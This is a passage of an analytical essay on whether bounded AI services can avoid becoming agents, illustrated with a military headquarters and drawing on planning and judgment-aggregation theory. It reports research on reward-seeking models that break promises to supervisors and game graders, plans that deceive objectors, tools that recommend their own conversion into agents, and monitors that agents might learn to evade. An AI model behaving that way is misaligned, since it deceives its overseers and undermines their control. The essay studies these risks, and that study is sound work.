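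Ngo also anticipates Drexler's likely reply, that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. He thinks the dispute would then return to its original question of how well a divided overseer competes with an undivided one. So his overseer argument depends on his earlier argument about inseparable work, and it adds little for anyone unconvinced by that one.

Developers could also avoid this problem by training the overseer on shorter episodes. If each episode were a single river crossing that ended on Friday, the overseer would have no training incentive to hoard trucks for the winter, but it also wouldn't learn to plan a winter campaign. Officers would keep control of the aims, but they would have to do the hardest integration, combining the crossings into a campaign, by hand.

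### A plan maker joined to a plan executor

In the online discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety, asked why someone couldn't just connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect both to the internet so that they could call other services. Drexler had written that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services because all its abilities must be integrated into one autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai did not see why this integration would add significant complexity.

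Shah had already tried to show that such a pair would be harmless. The planner thinks for an hour and returns a plan. The executor takes a plan in progress and performs the next step. Both are bounded, and together they are generally intelligent, but Shah expected no "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are aims such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any larger aim. Dai replied that a planner asked to cure cancer can stop after an hour and still produce a plan that includes deceiving the people who might object. Officers could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry would remove the part of the planner that makes plans readable and send its output straight to the executor.

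Shah conceded that the subgoals had moved up a level, from the service into the plan. He felt this made them easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan and ask for one that interprets the request sensibly, but he admitted he couldn't say exactly why. He also thought Drexler would not call the pair an AGI agent. The pair has whatever goal its user typed in that day, and no training process has directed the pair as a whole towards one long-term goal.

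Dai seems to have the better argument about the integrator. A planner and an executor that run in a loop, with fresh reports after every step, will change what they do when the effects change. Together they therefore meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, even if neither does alone. Shah's side can still point to a difference in where the danger lies and who can see it. For example, if a written plan tells the executor to cut the general's telephone line, a colonel can catch it.

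That protection requires the plan to exist in a separate, readable form. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied simulated agents that had to explore, remember where food was and survive. The agents had no built-in planning component, yet they developed memory for food patches and an implicit form of planning, which the researchers could recover only with analytical tools inspired by neuroscience. Foraging is very different from commanding a division, but the study shows that training can make a system plan without producing a separate planner, in which case the colonel has no written plan to read.

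Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed Drexler another dilemma, which Drexler quotes in his reply. Soares expected that anyone who split AI into services would either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services irrelevant, or put so much general intelligence into one of them that it posed the entire alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Ngo's dilemma is about degrees of power, but Soares assumes that intelligence has a core that can't be divided, so the service that contains it is the one that matters.

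Drexler answered that Soares had confused two proposals. The argument under discussion, he said, was that very intelligent systems would find it hard to collude against people under conditions that are quite natural to set up. It did not assume that anyone must limit the intelligence of the parts. Asked what use weaker systems would be when stronger ones arrived six months later, he replied that systems working on tasks with limits on time and resources could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on a defence. People could use them to build strong defences first, which would limit the effect of whatever a later agent planned.

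This is a serious answer to the fear of catastrophe, but it is also a large concession to Soares about the integrator. If one of the parts can be superintelligent, the whole is no longer safe because its parts are narrow, and the headquarters has to rely on its critics and monitors to restrain a planner that may understand the battle better than they do. In the passage Drexler quotes, Soares asserts that intelligence has an indivisible heart but gives no reason.

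### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Even if people can build an integrator that isn't an agent, they may not want to keep it that way. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, compares "tool AIs", which compute answers and leave people to act on them, with "agent AIs", which act. Branwen argues that agents have the advantage in both economics and intelligence.

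The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system limits it to twice its present speed. If a headquarters needs four hours for each decision cycle and officers' reviews take three of them, instant planning by AI makes the cycle only a third faster. As the AI improves, humans account for more of the remaining delay, so there is more to gain by removing them.

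The argument about intelligence is less familiar and bears more directly on integration. Branwen claims that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which parts of its input to examine closely, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and what to observe next, while a pure tool has to work with what it is given. Suppose the division has 100 drone flights for examining ten possible crossing sites. A fixed schedule gives each site ten. An agent might give each site two, find that eight are hopeless, and divide the remaining 80 flights between the other two, which then get 42 each. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, its estimates for those two sites are about twice as precise as the fixed schedule's.

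Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He adds the condition that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh its losses.

I think he is right that a good integrator will have to choose what to look at and when to stop thinking, and by Kenton and colleagues' test such a system is an agent.

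But Branwen uses "action" so broadly that it includes the attention mechanism in a translation program, which sets the weight given to each word of the source text. In this sense, even Drexler's translator acts. And a system that chooses where to send drones until Friday need not take into account any effects after Friday. The argument makes it likely that integrators will choose actions for their effects, but it doesn't establish how far ahead those effects extend.

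Branwen also lists among agents' advantages that they can design themselves and choose their own training data. Drexler can answer that separate development services would do both, but this takes longer. If the enemy starts using decoy guns on Wednesday, an integrator that learns on the job may learn to recognise them by the evening, while the headquarters that relies on a development service has to wait for a new image recogniser.

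Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. When a user asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the tool, which may be the most capable thing they have. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the tool, the better this plan works. The plan need not be that explicit, and might just lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

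Drexler's defence against manipulative advice is to score a planner only on the value of its plans. That does not address this problem, because Armstrong's planner can be honest. If the crossing would go better with the planner directing the guns and trucks minute by minute, an honest planner will recommend that, and the officers will have good reason to agree.

One commenter on *Tools want to become agents* objected that a tool with a finite instruction, such as "do this and stop", would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that the tool may stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still contain an agent. Another reply accepted that the argument holds in a toy set-up, and that how far it generalises to real systems is a much longer question. Officers can also write a constraint into the specification, for example that a human must approve every strike, and the planner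 would then look for the best plan within that limit. So the officers may be tempted by a plan that contains an agent, but they can resist if they are willing to accept a somewhat worse one. A third commenter had the more ordinary worry that people will make a tool more of an agent one small step at a time because each step seems like a good idea, and Clark's plans for his assistants look a good deal like that.

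### Integrated systems without long-term aims

Shah ended up between the two camps. He separated two questions that both sides tended to conflate: whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and tightly integrated, and whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals.

He disagreed with Drexler on the first point. He expected modular systems to come first and integrated ones to replace them gradually, task by task, as computing power, data and model size grew. Computer vision, language processing and robotics had all made this shift, with large gains in performance. He suspected that people solve big problems in a structured way only because their brains are too small to solve them otherwise. He granted that a modular system would cope better with situations unlike its training, which is an important advantage when an enemy is trying to create such situations.

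On the second he was much closer to Drexler. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. His one remaining worry was "inner optimisers", systems that come out of training with a different goal from the one their developers trained for.

If Shah is right, the headquarters could end up with an integrator that nobody can take apart but that still stops on Friday. It would be an agent only in the thin sense that it adapts its actions to their effects. But the staff could no longer tell what information each part had, and would find it harder to notice when a part misbehaved. Drexler has since accepted some opacity of this kind. He thinks people need to understand proposals, but have much less need to understand the process that developed them, since even human engineers can't do their work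 in words alone. That is reasonable for a bridge, because the finished drawing contains what matters, but a plan of attack can look reasonable on paper for reasons its readers can't reconstruct.

### Whether training produces aims

Ngo's "if it is goal-oriented" and Shah's worry about inner optimisers both concern what training does to a system, and by 2026 researchers could test some of this. Most of the tests involve reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models learn to aim for what the grader rewards instead of what the people who set the task want. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what those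 people want.

The researchers, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on some 9,000 invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's implied the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, its belief about the grader is driving its behaviour. The grader's and users' preferences had to be opposed because, in early trials that described only one party's taste, models inferred that other parties shared it, so nobody could tell whom they were trying to please.

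To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one long training run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed relatively little.

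In a further test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The researchers also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating versions.

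This is almost a direct application of Kenton and colleagues' definition, since the models changed their behaviour when they came to believe that it would affect their reward differently. It is good evidence that training can give a model a target its developers did not choose. That target may be quite short-term, however. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, which differs from wanting power over the years to come. This is less reassuring for an integrator, because if Ngo is right about long episodes, the "current episode" might be a whole campaign.

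*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this type of training. Comparing two model families with different training histories can't show which difference is responsible, but it does show that reinforcement learning by itself is not enough to produce the effect.

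Variety in the training may be part of the explanation, and it matters especially here because anyone training an integrator for arbitrary tasks would make the training as varied as possible. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, suggests why this could favour reward-seeking. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of practice. If all of them are river crossings, the specific skills of crossing rivers get 1,000 rounds. If the developers spread them evenly over 100 kinds of operation, the skills specific to each kind get ten, but the habit of working out what the grader wants is useful in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end, provided the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework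 for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it across several training set-ups and models. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

But reward-seeking is only one of the traits that work across environments. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic does too, and another replied that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning people want from AI. Varied training might therefore give an integrator a general skill at sequencing steps and making trade-offs without giving it a new aim. Whether this skill or reward-seeking spreads faster would depend on how much reward each earns and how common each is at the start.

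*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes that dependence exact with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each behaviour grows in proportion to its reward, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between trait and reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose half of an integrator's attempts begin by guessing what the grader counts, and these get an average reward of 0.8 while the rest get 0.4. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so after one step the share of attempts that begin with guessing rises by about 0.17, from 50% to 67%. The guessing can spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it is correlated with reward. But if no attempt shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, however useful it would have been. In small language models, the equation's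 predictions matched the actual changes very closely.

None of these studies trained a model to coordinate tools. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly programming, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that a product would get. An integrator's situation is still similar in one worrying respect. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader, and Drexler's scheme surrounds the planner with critics and monitors. A planner that had learned to satisfy graders would write plans that satisfy the critics, and those plans would work only when the critics were right. The method Højmark and colleagues used could test for this quite directly. Researchers would teach two copies of a coordinating model opposite beliefs about whether the commander or the exercise's scorers want the bridge left standing,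 give both copies the same five tools, and compare whether each copy's plan spares the bridge.

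## The view that the connected system is itself the general intelligence

Drexler and his critics disagree about the integrator, but they all look for the danger in a component. Ngo worries about the overseer and Soares about whichever service contains the heart of intelligence, while Drexler tries to keep every service's task bounded. Tomašev and colleagues suspect there may be no such component, because a network can have general ability that none of its members has. Drexler accepts that integrated services would amount to general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues add that general intelligence might first arrive this way, in a network that nobody designed for the purpose or immediately recognises as generally intelligent.

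The patchwork AGI hypothesis starts from the unevenness of AI skills. In December 2025, a model could reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. If one agent lacks a skill that another has, and the two can find each other, the gap closes without anyone training a better model. Most safety methods don't fit this case, because they assume that one developer has one powerful system and can test it, correct it and decide whether to release it.

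### How a network could become general

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system of agents that reports on a company's finances. The system can do financial analysis, though no single agent in it can. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

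On a larger scale, an agent that receives a task would pass it to whichever agent is most skilled or has the right tools. If no agent is good enough, the agents could split the task, restate it or work on it together. This would let the network get around the limits of its members, such as how much text one model can take in at once. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor such networks. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and suppliers tune these for particular uses. AGI would then be less an entity than a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

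None of this can happen unless the agents can connect. Without a common standard, ten agents might need 45 links, one for each pair, and a hundred agents might need 4,950. A standard reduces this to one connector per agent. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI systems to sources of data, and Google's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of standards may do as much to produce general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if the cost falls close to zero, it could grow dense faster than anyone can build safety measures for it.

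General ability might accumulate slowly, or it might jump with a better orchestrator. Suppose a network already has every skill a twenty-step job needs, and one wrong choice of agent ruins the job. An orchestrator that chooses correctly 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such jobs (0.9 to the power of 20). One that chooses correctly 99% of the time will finish about 82%. The specialists are the same in both cases, so testing them would not predict the jump. But the whole gain in this example comes from a single component, which fits Ngo's argument about the overseer at least as well as it fits the patchwork hypothesis.

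### Networks without an orchestrator

Tomašev and colleagues also allow that patchwork AGI might emerge without a central orchestrator. Agents could borrow or buy skills directly from each other, as long as they could find out which agents offer them. Such a network would have no integrator to inspect. There is little sign so far of language models organising themselves this way.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes 25 agents drawing on a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels, could see the whole picture, and had instructions to observe what was happening and do something together with the others. People who play this game usually begin with noise and gradually arrive at shared shapes. In the first phase of the work, when the agents had no constraints, they drew elaborate designs and gave sophisticated reasons for them, but the canvas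 as a whole looked like a collage. This shows that capable agents that can see the whole situation don't necessarily coordinate, even when asked to.

Larger groups seem to have similar trouble. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that language models that write eloquent posts and reason fluently on standard tests can't sustain a discussion among several parties. *Superminds Test* (2026) reviews earlier multi-agent systems and finds that most have fewer than 20 agents and owe their collective ability to "engineered scaffolding", meaning the structure their designers put around them.

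In the systems that work, somebody did much of the integration beforehand by deciding which agent talks to which, and about what. This doesn't refute Tomašev and colleagues, since real markets also depend on rules that people wrote. But removing the orchestrator may only move its work into the rules, and rules written in advance, like a fixed pipeline, cover only what the people who wrote them thought of.

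### People inside the network

A patchwork AGI might also use people. This could make the idea trivial, because almost any system can do everything a human can if it is allowed to ask one. Tomašev and colleagues answer that the network still counts as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets the objectives, does the coordinating, and gives people only narrow or physical jobs.

The headquarters with five tools could work in two ways. In one, software plans the truck routes and a colonel decides whether to spare the bridge. In the other, software decides about the bridge and asks the colonel only to confirm that a blurred shape in a photograph is a crane. Both have a human in the loop, but only the second would qualify. This distinction is a good one, but it creates a problem for another passage in the same paper, which describes the main human role in a mature agent economy as "orchestration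 and verification". If people still do the orchestrating, they are supplying the integration, so the machines are not general on their own.

### Recognising and containing it

A patchwork AGI would have no launch date and no single system to examine. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Monitors would track the hardest tasks the best coalitions of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, to find stable, busy clusters that might be turning into "intelligence cores". Because the change may be gradual, the rate of growth could be more informative than any threshold.

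It is easy for a connected system to solve tasks that no member can solve alone. An image recogniser connected to a target ranker does so, since neither can turn footage into a target list by itself. Whether a system counts as a general intelligence therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement of breadth, and Tomašev and colleagues don't say how much breadth is enough.

They propose four layers of defence for containment, arguing that no single measure will suffice. The first is the design of the market where agents deal with each other. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored channels and would have identities tied to a legal owner. They would put down deposits before taking on risky work and lose them for misbehaving. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. Agents would also pay for harm they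 cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee because it makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

The second layer is a minimum standard for each agent, which must resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and leave a record that people can audit. The third layer is monitoring, by automated systems that watch for unusual patterns and trained people with the authority to intervene. Some of the alarm thresholds would be secret, because agents with access to them might learn to stay just below them. The fourth layer, outside the market, is law and regulation, including liability, insurance, technical standards and limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate.

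If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all of them. If the layers all have the same blind spot, the figure could be close to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues say the failures need to be largely uncorrelated, but other parts of their paper suggest this could be hard to achieve. They note that agents may be copies of one base model, and propose using AI judges to check whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. A judge that is a copy of the agent it judges will tend to overlook the same things.

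They also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate dealings between agents more easily than processes inside a model. That is plausible while agents exchange text, but less so if Drexler is right that they will switch to vectors. A powerful network or company might also take control of the systems that enforce the rules.

### Firms, markets and group agents

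A network can have general ability without having aims. Looking at human groups can help us judge whether a patchwork AGI would also be an agent, since philosophers have studied them for longer. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring them closer to how it would like them to be.

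By these conditions, List counts firms, courts and states as agents in their own right. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, workers on strike, and villagers cooperating on a shared project. He takes group agents seriously because, he argues, social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. He describes them as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Some philosophers reply that only the individuals are real agents and the group is a useful fiction. This hardly matters for safety, because if treating a military division as an agent correctly predicts where it will attack, its enemy should use that prediction even if the agency is a fiction.

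Tomašev and colleagues compare patchwork AGI to both firms and financial markets, but only firms meet List's conditions for agency. A firm has accounts and forecasts, a profit target, and staff who carry out its decisions. A market arguably has something like beliefs, because its prices combine what thousands of traders know. But a wheat market has no preferred price for wheat and does nothing to reach one. A network that resembles a market could therefore have very wide abilities without being an agent. It would still have dangers, such as crashes and collusion. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

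Under this distinction, the headquarters is like the firm because it keeps a picture of the battle, has an objective, and has guns and trucks. This holds whether officers, a program or an AI model does the integrating, provided the picture and the objective guide what the guns and trucks do. Hanson's point about firms suggests that such systems will be common. If companies keep work in-house when its parts have to fit tightly together, the jobs that need the most integration will tend to produce networks organised like firms, which are the networks most likely to be agents.

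### Three assessors and one strike

A group needs consistent judgements to act sensibly, but it may lack them even when each member's judgements are consistent. Suppose the headquarters uses three assessment models to check each proposed strike. A strike should go ahead only if the target is valid (a real gun, say, and not a decoy) and the route to it is open. Model A reports that both conditions are met, B reports a valid target but a closed route, and C reports an open route but an invalid target.

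| | Target valid? | Route open? | Valid and open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | yes | yes | yes |
| Assessor B | yes | no | no |
| Assessor C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. By majority vote, the headquarters holds that the target is valid and that the route is open, but denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where most of the judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, yet most still find the defendant not liable.

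List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question. No such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

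The table is enough to prove this for three assessors. "The target is valid", "the route is open" and "they are not both true" each have two votes, so a rule that treats all assessors alike and all questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them is too, because a complete set of answers includes either a statement or its denial. A rule that rejects "they are not both true" must therefore accept that the target is valid and the route is open, even though it has rejected both of those statements.

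A group that wants coherent judgements must therefore do more than count votes on each question. It could let one assessor's opinions always prevail. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reports a later theorem showing that such a dictatorship is the only option left if the group gives up equal weight but keeps the other demands. The group could instead require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit show that, with three connected questions, requiring more than two thirds is enough to prevent contradiction, but among three assessors that means unanimity, so the headquarters would reach no view about this target. Or it could vote only on the separate conditions and derive the conclusion by logic, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach.

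A programmer could write the premise-driven rule in a few lines, and it needs no knowledge of war and has no aims. This counts in Drexler's favour, because a completely bounded component is doing a real piece of integration. But the choice of rule changes the outcome. With the same assessors holding the same opinions, the headquarters fires if it votes on the conditions but not if it votes directly on whether to fire.

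A third condition can make the effect more extreme. Suppose the strike also requires enough ammunition, and each assessor doubts a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the premise-driven rule orders a strike that all three assessors oppose. In cases like this it makes sense to say that the group has a judgement of its own. An officer who asked each assessor whether to fire would hear three noes and wrongly expect the system not to fire.

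A fixed rule is easy to choose for a checklist but harder to choose when judgements accumulate over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. It can accept the cuts or break one of its promises, and logic does not determine which it should do. Similarly, a headquarters might decide on Monday to spare a bridge and on Tuesday to stop all enemy movement across the river, then see enemy trucks approaching the bridge on Wednesday. A rule that always favours the earlier decision is consistent, but it could commit the division to Monday's view of a battle that has changed. List and Pettit note that nothing about the propositions themselves marks some of them as premises. Whatever chooses the premises has to know what the operation is for if it is to choose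 well in a situation nobody foresaw.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that List and Pettit's conditions are neither a natural description of how groups judge nor a natural standard for how they should. People who disagree usually talk. If B explained why the target is valid, C might change its judgment, and the dilemma would disappear. The objection is fair for human staffs. But software that collects three outputs and counts them fits the conditions almost exactly, so the theorem may apply better to simple networks of machines than to the committees that inspired it.

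### How narrow the parts are

The patchwork hypothesis offers less support for narrow tools than it seems to. Agents B, C and D have different jobs, but an agent in this literature is typically a general language model with some tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues say that the structure around a model can make it a specialist in practice, though this often makes it perform worse elsewhere. Such an agent is narrow in its role, as in Drexler's later work. Agent A also has to know that a financial report needs filings, then figures, then a trend. *Holos* (2026), which proposes a web-scale network of agents as a route to AGI, describes its members as each "specialized, biased, and limited", but it too uses language models. These examples show general models becoming more capable together, but they don't show that an image recogniser, a ranker and a scheduler would do the same.

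Tomašev and colleagues can reply that they never claimed otherwise, since "sub-AGI" only means less than fully general. Kilov (2026) goes further in *Emergence is Overrated*, arguing that millions of truly narrow modules with no unifying principle would count as general intelligence. He is answering Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who think intelligence means doing more with less, by applying a few deep ideas to many problems, and who contrast it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

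Kilov responds that human experts are much like those calculators. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding a hidden figure in a picture puzzle, and expert bridge players adapt less well than novices to arbitrary rule changes. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 in ordinary play, but a month later only drew 3–3 with him when both had computers to work out the tactics. If we call such people intelligent, Kilov says, we should say the same of an "archipelago" of expert machines.

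He makes a good case that intelligence can consist largely of narrow skills, but some of his evidence also shows how much depends on what connects them. Experimenters had people read about a general who had to take a fortress whose roads were mined to explode under a large force. He split his army into small groups that converged from every side. The readers then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When people read the story as part of a memory task, 3 out of 15 found the answer. When they were told to use the story as a hint, all of them found it in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of it in another.

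Both groups had the knowledge they needed, but only one was given a hint about which piece to use. Selecting the relevant knowledge is integration, and an archipelago of narrow tools with no source of such hints could have every skill a task requires and still fail at it. In the computer-assisted chess games, the machines handled tactics, while the humans decided which goals those tactics should serve.

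The reasons for expecting a patchwork first have also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models managed software tasks of under three hours. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. On that estimate, a job that costs $100 today will cost about $6 in two years, and a specialist that does it for half the price will save $3 instead of $50. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper, which may be true, but $3 pays for very little integration.

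### Whether the label identifies the danger

If ability spread across a network counts as general intelligence, then an ordinary division headquarters apparently has it too. Its staff can collectively write, calculate, treat the wounded and negotiate with a mayor, though no one member can do all of these. General intelligence would then have existed for centuries, and the label would not help us identify which organisations to fear. List retells the story of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level. The company had plenty of general ability, and the passengers died because its safety procedures were terrible.

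One answer is to set a higher standard. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, which any sizeable company already meets. They say a superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They set this bar so high partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. It excludes every existing organisation, but it measures ability, and an organisation can do great harm with much less ability than that.

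Tomašev and colleagues' own condition is that the network, not its human members, sets the objectives. This comes closer to capturing the danger. It excludes the ordinary headquarters and includes the one where the colonel only identifies cranes. But it would also apply to a network with a harmless objective and a fixed end date, so it has to be combined with some account of how far the objectives extend.

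One can also accept that firms and armies are generally intelligent and ask what would change if machines replaced their members. Genewein and colleagues point out that software can run faster than people and that anyone can copy it along with its memories. Tomašev and colleagues add that a single coordinating agent could deal directly with all the others, without layers of management. A human staff is slow, and its members sleep, leak to newspapers and sometimes refuse orders. This hinders an organisation with good aims, but it also limits the harm that one with bad aims can do. In a network of copies of a single model, an argument that persuades one copy to go along with a bad order will probably persuade the rest.

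## Whether planning can be done without general understanding

Drexler thinks a bounded tool can plan, while Ngo thinks an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built programs that plan with no understanding of their subject. Such programs can do a good part of the integration that the headquarters does.

### How a classical planner works

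A classical planner takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The situation, or state, is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write all this in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. Similar actions would bring fuel from a depot to the river.

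| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | truck at depot, fuel at depot | fuel on truck, fuel no longer at depot |
| Drive | truck at depot, road from depot to river | truck at river, truck no longer at depot |
| Unload | truck at river, fuel on truck | fuel at river, fuel no longer on truck |

At the start, the truck and the fuel are both at the depot, and the goal is "fuel at river". Two actions are possible, loading the fuel and driving off empty. The planner works out the state each action would produce, then the states that could follow those, and continues until it reaches one in which the goal holds. It returns the plan "load, drive, unload". The planner does not use the meaning of "fuel" or any other name, so it would find the same plan if someone replaced every name with random letters.

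This problem has only six states, because the truck can be in two places and the fuel in three. With ten places, ten trucks and twenty loads, each of which could be at any of the places or on any of the trucks, the number of states has 37 digits. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which are rough estimates of how far a state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first. A very crude heuristic counts the loads that have not arrived.

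No known heuristic makes every planning problem manageable. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is in general PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, a simple planning language from which PDDL descends. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and every known method for solving them takes exponentially long in the worst case. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* that the result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The exact difficulty with one of each is still unknown.

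Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 discs from one peg to another takes at least 1,048,575 moves. But Bylander's result applies to any planner, so a human staff or a general AI faces the same worst cases as a narrow planner, and the result is no reason to prefer one over another.

The usual remedy is hierarchical planning, in which the planner settles an outline before it fills in details. Skidmore's *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2* describes SIPE-2, a hierarchical planner from the research institute SRI International. SIPE-2 expands all the goals at one level before it moves down to the next. It therefore has fewer actions to consider at each level, and it can find a conflict before working out details it would have to undo. In a January 1992 demonstration for U.S. Central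 Command and the Pentagon, a system built on SIPE-2 started from the goal of protecting a country from hostile neighbours. It chose a type of mission, such as deterrence, and set a subgoal for countering each threat. It then assigned a force to each subgoal and added another subgoal to get that force there in time.

SIPE-2's developers built in the levels, which matched the American chain of command, so the program didn't have to infer that choosing a mission comes before choosing a brigade. The developers also supplied about 1,200 logical statements about the world and between 50 and 100 kinds of action.

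SIPE-2 could also do some replanning. It stored the reason for each action and the conditions it expected to hold without any action to bring them about. None of the headquarters' five tools keeps such a record. Suppose the plan includes strikes on guns on the far bank only so that engineers can build a bridge safely, and a report arrives that the guns have gone. The planner can drop the strikes and keep the bridge without understanding war. But something has to infer from pictures of empty fields that the guns have gone, when they may only be hidden.

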